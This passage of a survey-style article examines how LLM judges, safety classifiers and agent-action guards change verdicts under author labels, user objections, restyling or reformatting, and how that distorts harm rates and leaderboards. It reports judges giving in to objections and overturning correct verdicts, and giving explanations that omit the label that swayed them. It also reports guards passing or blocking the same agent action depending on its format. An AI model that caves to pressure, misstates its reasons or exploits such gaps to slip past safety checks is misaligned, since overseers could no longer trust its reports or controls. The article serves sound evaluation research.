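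Different verdicts prove an error only if the two versions mean the same thing. That isn't certain here, because Claude wrote all the rules and no person reviewed them before the test.

### A verdict that stays when it should reverse

A judge can also fail in the opposite way, by keeping its verdict when the meaning of a criterion reverses. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* using HealthBench, a set of health conversations with criteria written by clinicians. They kept each conversation and answer fixed and reversed one criterion. The verdict reversed as expected for 16.8% of answers written by a Gemma model and 32.2% of those by a Llama model.

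The judge in both tests was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model by current standards. Gemma and Llama only supplied the answers. Another small model, Mistral-7B, wrote the reversed criteria. Bagaria and colleagues inspected the results by hand but don't report how many reversals failed the check.

In most of the unchanged verdicts, the judge marked both the original and the reversed criterion as violated. This happened for 82.4% of the Gemma answers and 64.7% of the Llama answers. It isn't always a mistake. Suppose the original criterion is that the answer recommends seeing a doctor, and the reversed one is that it advises against seeing a doctor. An answer that never mentions doctors violates both. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) makes the same point about moral statements. Anyone who agrees that a person should act must reject the claim that the person should not, but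 can consistently reject both claims. The expected rate of reversal is 100% only if each reversed criterion is the exact negation of the original.

Marking both versions as satisfied is harder to excuse. This happened for only 8 of the 1,000 Gemma answers, which might suggest that the judge was paying attention to the criterion. But it seldom marked anything as satisfied. It did so for 133 answers under one version of the criterion and 51 under the other. If the two verdicts were unrelated, both would be "satisfied" for about

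1,000 × 0.133 × 0.051 ≈ 7

answers. For the Llama answers, the same calculation gives about 29, and the actual number was 31. A judge that followed the criterion would have had almost none. Differences between conversations could hide some sensitivity, but the totals show no sign of it.

A second test by Bagaria and colleagues suggests that this judge was weak at the task. They kept the criterion fixed and had Mistral-7B write one answer to satisfy it and one to violate it. The judge's verdicts changed in the right direction for 37.7% of 493 pairs and in the wrong direction for 17.8%, or about 60% accuracy. Random verdicts would give 25% in each direction. The judge also ran at a temperature of 1, so an unknown number of its reversals were noise. The low rates on HealthBench are therefore a poor guide to how stronger judges would perform.

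The opposite habit, accepting everything, can go unnoticed if all the questions have the same polarity. In an example from *FramingQA* (2026), a model answers "Yes" both to "Is this a courts question?" and to "This is not a courts question, correct?" Such a model would score 100% on a test of only true statements, but 50% on a test that paired each statement with its exact negation. A judge that always answered "violated" would also score 50% on the paired test.

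## Does a judge change its verdict when told who wrote the text, or when someone objects?

A judge often receives more than the text it has to assess. The prompt may name the author, the filename may mention a model, or a user who dislikes the verdict may ask the judge to reconsider. Any of these can reverse the verdict even though the text is the same. This extra information is harder to dismiss as irrelevant than the order in which two answers appear, because an author's expertise can be evidence that a claim is true, and an objection can be correct.

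### The same statement with a different author

*Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025) tested whether a model's agreement with a statement depends on who is said to have written it. Four models (OpenAI's o3-mini, Deepseek Reasoner, xAI's Grok 2 and a large Mistral model) each wrote 50 short statements on each of 24 topics in politics, health and society. Each model then rated its agreement with all 4,800 statements from 0 to 1, with a brief explanation, under ten conditions, for a total of 192,000 ratings. One condition named no source. The others attributed the statement to "a person", to a person from China, France or the US, to an unspecified language model, or to one of the four models.

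When no source was named, average agreement was mostly above 90%. Attributing the text to "a person from China" lowered agreement in all four models. It fell most in Deepseek Reasoner, a Chinese model, by 6.18 percentage points. On international politics, Deepseek's agreement fell by 24.43 points, compared with 14.22 for Grok 2, 4.51 for Mistral (not statistically significant) and 2.64 for o3-mini.

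Some individual ratings changed far more. The table shows four of Germani and Spitale's examples, each comparing a text's rating when it was attributed to "a person" with its rating when it was attributed to a person of a stated nationality.

| Judge | Statement in favour of | Nationality given | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepseek Reasoner | Taiwan's sovereignty | China | 85 → 0% |
| Deepseek Reasoner | Ukraine's position in the war | China | 95 → 15% |
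| Deepseek Reasoner | Media freedom | China | 95 → 20% |
| Grok 2 | Universal public healthcare | US | 95 → 0% |

In its first explanation for the Taiwan statement, Deepseek accepted the argument as coherent but noted that it overlooked complexities of the One-China policy. In its second, it reasoned that a Chinese person should be expected to support the One-China principle, and rejected the statement for departing from it. Grok 2 likewise objected that the healthcare statement didn't fit the American system. Germani and Spitale think the models adopt the view they expect the author to hold and judge the statement from that view.

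Each model rated each statement only once per condition, so noise may have contributed to any single example. The averages are more reliable, and they show that the effect was concentrated in a few topics. Deepseek's agreement under Chinese attribution fell by 23.19 points on Ukraine and rose by 1.17 on Gaza. As the three political topics had equal numbers of statements, the fall on Taiwan must have been about

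3 × 24.43 − 23.19 + 1.17 ≈ 51 points.

Chinese attribution lowered Deepseek's average agreement with the Taiwan statements from about 79% without a source to about 28%, which changed the average verdict from agreement to disagreement. Two of the 24 topics, Taiwan and Ukraine, account for about half of Deepseek's overall fall in agreement. Chinese attribution had no visible effect on environmental topics. Attribution to an unspecified language model changed average agreement by less than one point in every model.

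The ratings measure agreement, not quality, and a judge can rate a statement low for agreement but high for argument. The journal version, *Source framing triggers systematic bias in large language models* (*Science Advances*, November 2025), dropped the word "evaluation" from its title. *Same Text, Different Filename* (Popov, 2026) tested newer models on writing quality and found only a weak trace of the same effect. It compared scores for documents named as coming from "Chen" and from "Sergey". Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon scored Chen's about 0.05 points lower out of 10, and GPT-6.1 Sol showed no difference.

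### Labels that change the winner

A forced choice between two texts tests for reversals more directly than an average score does. In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) took 30 exercises, in English translation, from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 French book that retells one trivial incident in 99 styles. They had GPT-4 write its own version of each exercise, then asked 556 people and 13 models which version better matched the style.

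The AI judges chose GPT-4's version 49.4% of the time without labels, 29.8% with correct labels, and 64.1% with swapped labels. The human participants' choices shifted in the same direction but much less, from 47.8% with correct labels to 61.5% with swapped ones. The original labels named Queneau, whose fame might have influenced the judges, but the plainer labels "Human-authored" and "AI-authored" had a similar effect on the models, even at temperature zero.

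In a second experiment, 14 models each judged versions written by all 14. Swapping the labels changed the same judge's pick in 32.5% of 5,846 comparisons and raised the AI versions' share of wins by 25.8 points. So about 29% of verdicts moved toward the text that had gained the human label, and about 3% moved the other way. The split is so uneven that most of these reversals must have been systematic.

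One exercise is a lipogram, a text that avoids a particular letter, here "e". The translation of Queneau's version contains no "e", while GPT-4's contains nine. The AI judges chose GPT-4's version in 23 of 36 runs when it was labelled as human-written, compared with 11 of 38 when it was correctly labelled as AI-written. GPT-4o Mini's stated reason for choosing it was that the text left out the letter. Human judges chose GPT-4's version less often when it was labelled as human-written (6 of 33, compared with 12 of 31).

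The judges' reasons changed with their choices. Under correct labels, they praised the phonetic spelling in the translation of Queneau's Cockney exercise and chose GPT-4's plainer version in only 9 of 39 runs. With the labels swapped, one judge called the same spelling "caricatured", and the judges chose GPT-4's version in 35 of 39 runs. The judges gave these explanations after choosing, so they may not describe how the choices were made. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) found that judges preferred answers attributed to experts, then humans, then language models, then unknown sources, but almost never mentioned the label in their explanations. A tester therefore can't rule out a label effect by reading the judge's reasons.

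Labels don't always have this much influence. *Label Effects* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that both people and model judges trusted the same content more when it was labeled as human-written. But *Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026) found a difference between people and models in rating the logic of news comments. The 505 participants gave comments containing a fallacy an average of 3.35 out of 5 when the comments were labeled as human-written, and 2.40 when they had no label. Ratings from GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not differ significantly between any two labels.

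This may be because a judge can find a fallacy in the comment itself, so the label has less influence on the verdict. The lipogram also had a checkable rule, but language models are poor at tasks that involve individual letters, so the judges may not have been able to apply it. Nahar and colleagues also used newer models and asked for ratings of single comments, which can hide small preferences that a forced choice would expose.

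### Does a judge prefer its own work?

Many studies have reported that judges give higher scores to their own outputs, but this isn't necessarily favouritism, since a strong model may write better answers. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, separated quality, authorship and labels by removing writing style from the task. Ten models each chose sets of 20 story ingredients from the same list of 200 ready-made sentences, then scored all the sets from 1 to 7 without knowing which model had chosen them.

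Kimi K2.6 scored its own sets 1.09 points higher than the other sets, but nearly every other judge also ranked Kimi's sets among the best. Chae and colleagues adjusted for the quality of each model's sets and the severity of each judge, and left out two judges that gave almost everything similar scores. After these changes, judges scored their own work an average of 0.003 points higher.

Next, they paired sets that a judge had scored almost equally, one of its own and one from another model. They told the judge that each set was "your own selection" or that it came from "another language model", sometimes truthfully and sometimes not. The average scores followed the label:

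| Who chose the set | Labelled as the judge's own | Labelled as another model's |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The judge gave its own set a higher average score than the other set when the labels were true (4.92 to 4.48) and a lower one when they were false (4.50 to 4.91). The labels shifted scores by an average of 0.43 points, while the original scores were at most 0.25 points apart. In a follow-up with research proposals, the "own" label raised overall scores by 0.20 points on a ten-point scale but lowered feasibility scores by 0.12.

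A judge may still favour its own writing when the text has a recognisable style. Popov had models from the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google families write 90 texts, and had GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon score them out of 10. Even without an author label, Sol scored its own family's texts 0.34 points higher than its general severity and the other judges' scores would predict. By the same measure, Argon scored its own family's texts 0.55 points higher and Sonnet scored its own family's 0.28 points lower. With only three judges, these estimates depend heavily on how the other two rated each family.

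Popov also tested labels on four documents of his own, which each judge scored 152 times under each of six filenames, such as "Document_from_Claude". The average effects were small partly because large effects on individual documents cancelled out. Sonnet scored a text about economics 0.75 points higher when the filename named Claude than when it named a rival, but scored a book extract 0.56 points lower. Across all four documents, its scores fell by an average of only 0.10 points. Changing the filename moved Sonnet's average score for a single document by up to 0.85 points, while the documents it scored highest and lowest were 1.9 points apart. A filename could therefore change which of two similarly scored documents ranked higher, but could not put the worst document above the best.

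How the judge receives the file also seems to matter. On the economics text, the Claude label raised Sonnet's score by 0.69 points when the filename was in the prompt, but lowered it by 0.28 points in a small test where Sonnet opened an uploaded file.

### Objections after the verdict

A judge can also reverse a verdict it has already given when someone objects. Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *Stability vs. Manipulability*, had GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini each compare 100 pairs of answers at temperature zero. Repeating the question changed 2 of the 200 verdicts, and a neutral request to reconsider changed none. They then argued for the answer the judge had rejected by expressing doubt, claiming that experts disagreed, or giving reasons. This reversed 49% of verdicts overall and 74% when they claimed that experts disagreed.

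The judges' stated confidence was not a useful warning that a verdict would reverse. On a scale from 0 to 100, they always gave a figure between 70 and 100, including for verdicts that later reversed.

Dutta and Moharir ran a second test in which the challenge favoured an answer chosen without regard to the first verdict, so it supported the judge about half the time. The reversal rate fell to 19.4% overall and 31.7% for appeals to experts. Some fall was inevitable, because a judge has no obvious reason to abandon a verdict that the challenger supports. But the judges also ended up choosing the favoured answer slightly less often than after a neutral request, by 1.8 points. If a is the share of verdicts that moved toward the favoured answer and b the share that moved away from it, then

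a + b = 19.4% and a − b = −1.8%,

which gives a ≈ 8.8% and b ≈ 10.6%. (This assumes that the neutral request again left the first verdicts unchanged.) The judges therefore reversed about as often when the challenge agreed with them as when it disagreed. When it disagreed, they reversed about 18% of the time, far below the 49% in the first test. Dutta and Moharir conclude that a challenge makes verdicts unstable without reliably steering them, but this doesn't explain the difference between the two tests. The 49% is thus a poor estimate of how often judges give in to objections in general.

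Even in the first test, 36% of reversals on pairs with human labels moved toward the answer people preferred, while the other 64% moved away from it. Most reversals were harmful largely because most first verdicts were right. The judges initially matched the human preference on 68% of labelled pairs, and the challenges overturned 45% of these correct verdicts and 54% of the wrong ones.

### When is a change of verdict justified?

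The name of a source can be a good reason to change a verdict about a fact. Suppose a judge can't check a claim and, from the text alone, thinks it 40% likely to be true. It then learns that a specialist endorses the claim, and that this specialist is four times as likely to endorse a true claim as a false one. By Bayes' rule,

new odds = old odds × P(endorses | true) / P(endorses | false) = (0.4/0.6) × 4 ≈ 2.7,

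which is a probability of about 73%. The verdict reverses from false to true, and it should.

The same reasoning does not justify the judges' verdicts on the lipogram. Once a judge has counted the letters, the author's identity adds no information, so the ratio in the formula is 1. In the Taiwan example, Deepseek's explanation gives a reason to doubt that a Chinese person wrote the statement, but no reason to think the statement is wrong. Someone who contradicts their own government may even be more credible, because doing so can be risky.

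Most of these experiments assign labels at random, which shows that the label caused the change. It doesn't show that the change was unreasonable, because nothing in the judge's input indicates that the label may be false. Experiments can isolate the unwarranted part by using questions that the text itself settles, so that any systematic effect of the label is an error. They can also give the judge the source's reliability and compare its response with Bayes' rule. In the example above, moving to 73% would be correct, while moving to 95% would give the source too much weight. Both designs should cross true authorship with the displayed label, as Chae and colleagues did, and repeat each condition to measure noise.

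A test of objections should vary whether the first verdict was right, whether the objection contains a valid reason, and whether the objector claims authority. A good judge would revise a wrong verdict when given a valid reason, whoever offered it, and keep a correct verdict when the objector offered only credentials. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) points to research on when people accept valid advice and when they reject errors. Tests of judges need both measures too, because a judge that never revised its verdict would reject good objections along with bad ones. In Dutta and Moharir's first test, the reversal rates for wrong and right verdicts differed by only 9 points, so the judges could barely tell when to change a verdict.

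### Hiding the source

The simplest remedy is to remove the author's name before the judge sees the text, but the writing may still reveal its source, as the unlabelled scores from Sol and Argon suggest. Even with Chae and colleagues' lists of ready-made sentences, a simple classifier was 50.7% accurate at identifying which of the ten models had chosen the sentences, compared with 10% by chance. The judges showed no clear preference for their own lists, so a detectable source doesn't always produce a bias. Chae and colleagues leave open whether withholding the author's name works reliably in other settings.

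A missing label can also affect the score. In Popov's first study, documents with a human name in the filename tended to score higher than those without a label, so removing the name from only some texts would create a new difference between them. Popov suggests scrambling all identifying metadata before the judge sees a document, though this leaves the author's style in place.

When a judge has to assess claims it can't check, hiding the source removes evidence that could have improved the verdict. Scoring the text both with and without the source keeps that evidence and shows how much it affects the score. Germani and Spitale recommend this comparison in a 2025 press release carried by idw, a German science news service. They also suggest a rubric that directs the judge to evidence, logic, clarity and counter-arguments. If the two scores differ, the tester still has to decide whether the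 source was relevant to the task.

An objection may contain the reason the first verdict was wrong, so one can't simply hide it from the judge. One could instead give that reason to a fresh judge, without the first verdict or the objector's credentials. Dutta and Moharir propose requiring the judge to identify a substantive error before it changes its verdict, but they don't test this. A judge that can invent a justification for a lipogram with nine forbidden letters might also invent an error.

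## How stable are the classifiers that decide whether an output is harmful?

In many safety tests, a model is given a list of harmful requests, a classifier marks each reply as harmful or harmless, and the result is the share marked harmful. Developers use these rates to compare models and decide whether a model is ready for release. If a neutral change to the classifier's input reverses some verdicts, the reported rate can change even though the model is just as safe as before.

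### From verdicts to a reported rate

A false positive is a harmless output that the classifier flags as harmful, and a false negative is a harmful output that it misses. Let h be the true share of harmful outputs, t the share of harmful outputs that the classifier catches (its recall), and f the share of harmless outputs that it flags (its false-positive rate). The reported rate is

R = h·t + (1 − h)·f.

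Suppose a classifier catches 90% of harmful outputs and flags 5% of harmless ones. If 100 of a model's 1,000 outputs are harmful, the classifier flags 90 of those and 45 of the rest, giving a harm rate of 13.5% instead of 10%. If only 20 are harmful, it flags 18 of those and 49 of the rest, giving 6.7% instead of 2%. If 500 are harmful, it gives 47.5% instead of 50%. The classifier therefore overestimates the harm rate of fairly safe models and underestimates that of very unsafe ones.

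One correction multiplies the reported rate by precision, the share of flagged outputs that really are harmful. With 100 harmful outputs, precision is 90/135, or 67%, which reduces the reported 13.5% to 9%. This removes the false positives but still leaves out the harmful outputs that the classifier missed. Dividing by the recall of 0.9 accounts for them and gives the true 10%. Precision depends on how common harmful outputs are, so a tester can't reuse the figure from another test. With only 20 harmful outputs, the same classifier's precision is 27%.

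In *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), a human annotator checked a Claude Sonnet 3.5 judge on 855 requests, each answered by an AI agent with and without access to stored memories.

| | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the judge | 114 (13.3%) | 287 (33.6%) |
| Flagged and harmful | 79 | 175 |
| Harmful but missed | 4 | 2 |
| All harmful answers | 83 (9.7%) | 177 (20.7%) |

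Memory raised the harmful rate by 20 percentage points according to the judge, but by only 11 according to the annotator. The judge flagged 4.5% of harmless answers without memory and 16.5% with it, so its errors accounted for almost half of the apparent effect. Its precision was 69% in one condition and 61% in the other, so each condition needs its own correction.

Checking only the flagged outputs can also mislead. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), people labelled 100 replies that a GPT-4o-mini judge had flagged and 100 that it had not. They found 99 of the flagged replies harmful, but also 13 of the others. If a judge with these error rates flagged 10% of a model's replies, the true rate would be

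0.10 × 0.99 + 0.90 × 0.13 ≈ 21.6%,

more than twice the reported rate, while the precision correction alone would give 9.9%. (The 13% comes from an even mix of three models and three benchmarks, so it may not hold for any one of them.)

### Accuracy near chance

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (March 2026, later at ICML) tests whether classifiers remain accurate when outputs differ in style from those their developers checked them on. The study took 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard safety benchmark, and collected replies from four open models. Some requests were plain, and others used known methods of getting past a model's refusals. People rated 6,642 replies from 1 (harmless) to 5 (fully compliant), with 3 or more counting as harmful. The study compared these labels with the verdicts of four classifiers: Aegis-Guard, HarmBench's own classifier, JailJudge and Llama Guard 3.

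Average accuracy, which the paper gives as 57% in one place and 53% in another, was only a little above the 50% that guessing would achieve on an even mix of harmful and harmless replies. HarmBench's classifier was right on as few as 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's replies to plain requests, and on up to 58% of Gemma 27B's. Changing the threshold would not have helped much. On Llama's replies, JailJudge scored a random harmful reply higher than a random harmless one between 48% and 64% of the time, depending on how the request was made.

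These figures don't describe ordinary outputs, because people labelled only replies that another classifier, StrongREJECT, had already flagged. This saved a lot of work, since most of the unflagged replies were refusals, but StrongREJECT had already misclassified every harmless reply in the set. Suppose two classifiers are each right on 90% of 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are harmful. The first flags 90 harmful outputs and 90 harmless ones. If the second flags 81 of those harmful outputs and half of the harmless ones, it is right on 126 of the 180, or 70%, which is 20 points below its accuracy on all 1,000 purely because of how the set was chosen.

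The filter also makes it hard to attribute the low accuracy to unusual style. Llama's replies to plain requests should have been among the least distorted, yet they were among the hardest to classify. Some disagreements may also reflect different definitions of harm. The labellers counted replies as harmful even if they complied only partially and included warnings, or gave instructions that wouldn't work. A classifier with a narrower definition would label some of these replies differently, even if it applied that definition correctly.

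The printed totals are also inconsistent. The paper lists 1,437 harmful replies as 78% of the set and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%, but 1,437 is 22% of 6,642. The percentages are probably swapped, because the paper also reports that the number of replies fell with each step up the five-point scale, so the top three levels can't hold more than 60% of them. The harmful share is StrongREJECT's precision on the set, so a reported harmful rate of 50% would become 39% if precision is 78%, but only 11% if it is 22%.

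Precision differed between the methods of getting past refusals. Of the findings, this one depends least on the filter, because measuring precision requires only flagged replies. In one comparison, the method that seemed most successful became the least successful after correction. That method can draw up to 10,000 replies per request, and the usual rule counts a success if the classifier flags any of them. With a false-positive rate of 0.1% and independent errors, 1,000 harmless replies would produce at least one false positive 63% of the time. *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged replies per request before concluding that a model has complied. At a precision of 22%, ten flagged replies would include a harmful one 92% of the time if the errors were independent, but errors on the same request probably aren't.

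### Apologies and writing style

*Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) changed the wording of replies but kept their harmful content, then had 11 language-model judges choose the safer of two replies, with ties allowed. In the first test, the two replies were identical except that one opened with an apology, so the right verdict was a tie. GPT-4 Turbo instead favoured the apologetic reply by a net 97 percentage points (wins minus losses), and GPT-4o favoured it by 83. Command R favoured the reply without the apology by 49 points. The apology barely affected Command R Plus's verdicts.

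The effect was much smaller when the replies came from different models. Adding an apology to all of one model's replies moved its win rate by 15 points with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, and by 1 point with Command R Plus or Mistral Large. The margin model predicts a larger effect on nearly identical replies because there is almost no gap in safety between them. The 98% is therefore a poor estimate of the distortion in an ordinary comparison, but 15 points is still far more than noise, since repeating the test changed up to 5.7% of a judge's verdicts and moved win rates by at most 0.6 points. A panel of three judges, chosen partly because their biases offset each other, reduced the effects of apologies and answer order but didn't remove them.

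Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, tested four dedicated classifiers on 100 replies, half of them harmful. They had a language model rewrite the replies as bullet points, as news and as a narrative. People who labelled the new versions agreed with the original labels at least 99% of the time. The table compares the original replies with the narrative versions.

| Classifier | Harmful replies missed | Harmless replies flagged |
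|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 12 → 36% | 22 → 14% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 50 → 70% | 10 → 4% |
| WildGuard | 2 → 12% | 12 → 6% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4 → 2% | 12 → 18% |

Three classifiers became more lenient and Llama Guard became slightly stricter. HarmBench missed three times as many harmful replies, but its accuracy fell only from 83% to 75% because it also produced fewer false positives. Bullet points changed the share of missed harm by no more than 2 percentage points for any classifier. The samples are small. WildGuard missed only five more harmful replies, which would give a p-value of about 0.06 on McNemar's test even if no verdict had moved the other way.

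The distance between a score and the threshold also affects how stable a classifier's verdict is. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) had six open classifiers score replies and their paraphrases from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe), with a threshold of 0.5. When the original reply scored at least 0.75, fewer than 1% of replies had any paraphrase that reversed the verdict. When it scored between 0.25 and 0.75, the share was 24 to 83%, depending on the classifier. However, the share was also 36 to 75% for replies that the classifiers had confidently rated unsafe. Those percentages may rest on few replies, and the small model that wrote and checked the paraphrases may have softened some hostile text.

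Training the classifier Granite Guardian 8B on paraphrases lowered its average reversal rate from 28% to 9%. But when Pinneri and Louizos tested it on styles the training hadn't included, such as legal language, the share of its confident "safe" verdicts that reversed rose from 19% to 27%.

### Classifiers released in 2026

Newer classifiers, called guards, also check the actions of AI agents, such as booking a hotel, and approve or block each one before the agent takes it. In *ToolRosetta*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) tested whether guards give the same verdict when an action is written as a structured record and as a shell command, a line of text that an operating system can run. A program converted each action to the other format and back to confirm that nothing had changed. The table shows results for seven of the eleven guards on 1,220 actions from the AgentDojo benchmark.

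| Guard | Harmless actions blocked, as a record | Change as a shell command |
|---|---|---|
| Safiron | 16% | +47.1 points |
| AgentDoG | 63% | +29.8 points |
| ShieldAgent | 40% | +26.8 points |
| TS-Guard | 8% | +21.2 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8% | +2.5 points |
| StepGuard | 4% | +0.3 points |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1% | 0.0 points |

The same research group released TS-Guard and StepGuard in 2026, but only TS-Guard was highly sensitive to the format. It also caught 6.6 percentage points more of the harmful actions, but not enough to offset the extra false positives. StepGuard's training contrasted different actions in the same context, which may have helped, but Demirkiran and Ernstberger note that five specialized guards are too few to identify the cause. Three of the others were designed to judge plans or whole sequences of actions and did poorly even on the structured records.

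Gemini 3.8 Flash reversed no verdicts on these actions, but on a second benchmark, AgentHarm, the shell format raised its false-positive rate by 3.4 points. For conversions like these, a short program can remove the problem by restoring the structured record before it reaches the guard. This fix wouldn't work for arbitrary code written by an agent.

### Stable verdicts can still be wrong

A classifier that never reacts to neutral changes can still report a badly wrong rate of harmful replies. *Who Judges the Judges?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared seven classifiers on about 35,000 replies in Chinese. About 20% were harmful according to the study's reference labels, which several models produced and experts audited in samples. WildGuard caught 23% of the harmful replies and flagged 3% of the harmless ones, while PolyGuard caught 43% and flagged 69%. With these figures, the formula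 for R gives a reported rate of about 7% for WildGuard and 64% for PolyGuard on essentially the same replies.

The harmful rate measured with a classifier can also depend on how its labels are counted. Qwen3Guard has a third label for disputed cases, and a tester has to decide how to count it. Counting disputed replies as safe gives a recall of 45% and a false-positive rate of 7%, while counting them as unsafe gives 60% and 15%. The same verdicts therefore produce a reported harmful rate of about 15% under the first method and about 24% under the second.

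Judges can also be too stable, keeping the same verdict when the definition of safety changes. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, found that irrelevant background information barely affected the overall performance of 13 judges. The researchers then changed the definition of safety in the instructions, for example by making any mention of self-harm safe and any mention of sexual content unsafe. On prompts in four languages, more than 15% of verdicts should have changed, but only about 5% did. Calling the two classes 1 and 2 instead of "safe" and "unsafe" more than doubled the number of verdicts that changed. The judges evidently could follow much of the new definition but tended to apply the one they had learned in training. An organization with its own safety policy therefore needs to test whether verdicts change when the policy does.

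### Comparing models and deciding on a release

When two models write in different styles, a classifier may make different errors on each. Suppose 20% of each model's outputs are harmful, but one model writes like the original replies in *Know Thy Judge* and the other like the narrative versions. With the HarmBench classifier's error rates from that study, the reported rate would be 35% for the first model and 24% for the second. The second would look much safer, and collecting more outputs would not correct the error.

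Subject matter can have a similar effect. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) checked a set-up of three automated evaluators against human labels on 600 examples. The set-up missed 33% of harmful replies about biology but only 11.4% of those about cyberattacks. If 20% of replies in each area were harmful, and the overall false-positive rate of 2.3% applied to both, the measured rates of harmful replies would be about 15% for biology and 20% for cyberattacks. Applying the same correction to both areas would still make biology look safer. The false-positive rate also varied by model. It was 4.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and less than 3% for every other model. A comparison therefore needs human labels for each model and area it includes.

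Release decisions often depend on harmful-output rates so low that most flagged outputs are false positives. If a developer requires a harmful-output rate below 1%, a classifier with a false-positive rate of 2.3% will fail a model that never produces anything harmful. At these rates there are few flagged outputs, so people can usually check each one and remove the false positives.

Harmful outputs that the classifier missed are harder to find because they are mixed in with the many harmless outputs it passed. People can check a random sample of the passed outputs. If they find no harmful ones in a sample of n, the true share of harmful outputs among those passed is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, which is 1% for a sample of 300 and 0.1% for 3,000. The developer can also restyle the candidate model's outputs and run the classifier again. If the model passes with one version of the outputs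 and fails with another, the decision has to rest on human labels. None of these checks covers outputs deliberately written to evade a classifier, which require separate testing.

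## When do reversed verdicts change a ranking?

A leaderboard score, like a harmful-output rate, is an average over many verdicts. Reversals that favour one system can cancel reversals that favour another, so the score may hardly change even when many verdicts do. Whether the ranking changes depends on how evenly the reversals split between the systems and how close their scores are.

### How reversals add up

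Suppose a judge compares systems X and Y on 500 prompts, and 100 verdicts reverse between two runs. Each reversal gives X one more win or one fewer. If both outcomes are equally likely and the reversals are independent, the net change has a standard deviation of √100 = 10 wins, or 2 percentage points of X's win rate. If all 100 reversals favour X, its win rate rises by 20 points.

When a share r of n verdicts reverses, the win rate typically moves by about √(r/n) if the reversals go in random directions, and by r if they all go the same way. Adding prompts reduces only the effect of random reversals. With 5,000 prompts and the same 20% reversal rate, random reversals would typically move the win rate by 0.6 points, but one-sided reversals would still move it by 20 points. The new maths grader on the Open LLM Leaderboard had a one-sided effect.

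### One pair of models, 17 runs

In October 2026, Yorke measured this cancelling on Arena-Hard v2.0. Each of the 500 coding and maths prompts had one fixed answer from GPT-4.1 mini and one from o3-mini. GPT-4.1 judged every pair in both orders at temperature zero, on a five-step scale from a clear win for one model to a clear win for the other. Yorke averaged the two verdicts to score each prompt as a win, a loss or a tie, then averaged over all prompts to give GPT-4.1 mini a score out of 100, where 50 is even. Yorke ran the default instructions three times and seven other versions twice each. The table compares some of the changes with the default.

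| What changed | Prompts with a different outcome | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (identical rerun) | 21.2% | 0.5 to 1.2 either way |
| Criteria that put accuracy first | 26.9% | −0.5 |
| Verdict only, without reasoning | 41.6% | −4.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | 38.3% | +0.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge | 35.0% | −4.0 |

(The last two rows come from single runs in May 2026.)

The three identical runs gave scores of 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5. Only 2.0% of prompts switched from a win for one model to a win for the other, and the remaining changes were into or out of a tie. Between the first two runs, 105 prompts changed outcome, 56 toward GPT-4.1 mini and 49 toward o3-mini, a split that could easily arise by chance.

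Two judges can give nearly the same score while disagreeing on many prompts. Using Gemini as the judge moved the score by 0.2 points but changed almost twice as many outcomes as a rerun did. Asking for the verdict alone, which also meant dropping several other instructions, more than doubled the share of ties and turned GPT-4.1 mini's small lead into an almost even score of 49.4. The verdict-only prompt was also much more repeatable, with 5.6% of outcomes changing on a rerun.

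A one-point change in score can change a model's rank when other models have similar scores. Yorke also scored GPT-4.1 mini by Arena-Hard's own method against 27 other models. It ranked 11th, 7th and 11th in the three identical runs, because several models scored within about two points of it.

The 21.2% is probably higher than usual, because Yorke chose two models already known to be almost even. The study covers one benchmark, one pair of models and, apart from the two substitutions, one judge family. It has no general set of human labels to show which verdicts were right.

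### Close models swap places

*Pinned and Still Unstable* ranked ten models in each of its ten identical runs. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, the top five models were the same every time on both Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 prompts. Lower down, Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 3.3 70B, with AlpacaEval 2 win rates of 39.6% and 39.3%, swapped places in 4 of the 10 runs.

A very low noise floor doesn't guarantee a stable ranking. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the steadiest of the four judges, yet its top five on Arena-Hard differed in at least 36% of pairs of runs, because the fifth and sixth models were almost tied.

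The choice of prompts adds more uncertainty than the judge's noise does. The study measured this with a bootstrap, recalculating the scores on 20,000 sets of prompts drawn at random from the original set, with repeats allowed. It treated two neighbouring models as indistinguishable if the higher one stayed ahead in fewer than 95% of the draws. In Gemini's Arena-Hard ranking, 6 of the 9 neighbouring pairs were indistinguishable. Averaging each prompt's ten verdicts, which removes most of the judge's noise, still left 6. For the other judges, averaging made at most one more pair distinguishable. Rerunning the judge therefore does little to separate models with close scores, and doing so requires more prompts.

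Changing the judge had a larger effect. Gemini and the two Claude Sonnet judges put 18 to 29% of model pairs in opposite orders on Arena-Hard, although some of the disagreement may come from a length limit that cut off about 13% of the answers. The study also checked 15 expected orderings, such as a newer model beating its predecessor. Twelve held in all ten of Gemini's runs, but only eight in every run of every judge.

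### When A beats B, B beats C and C beats A

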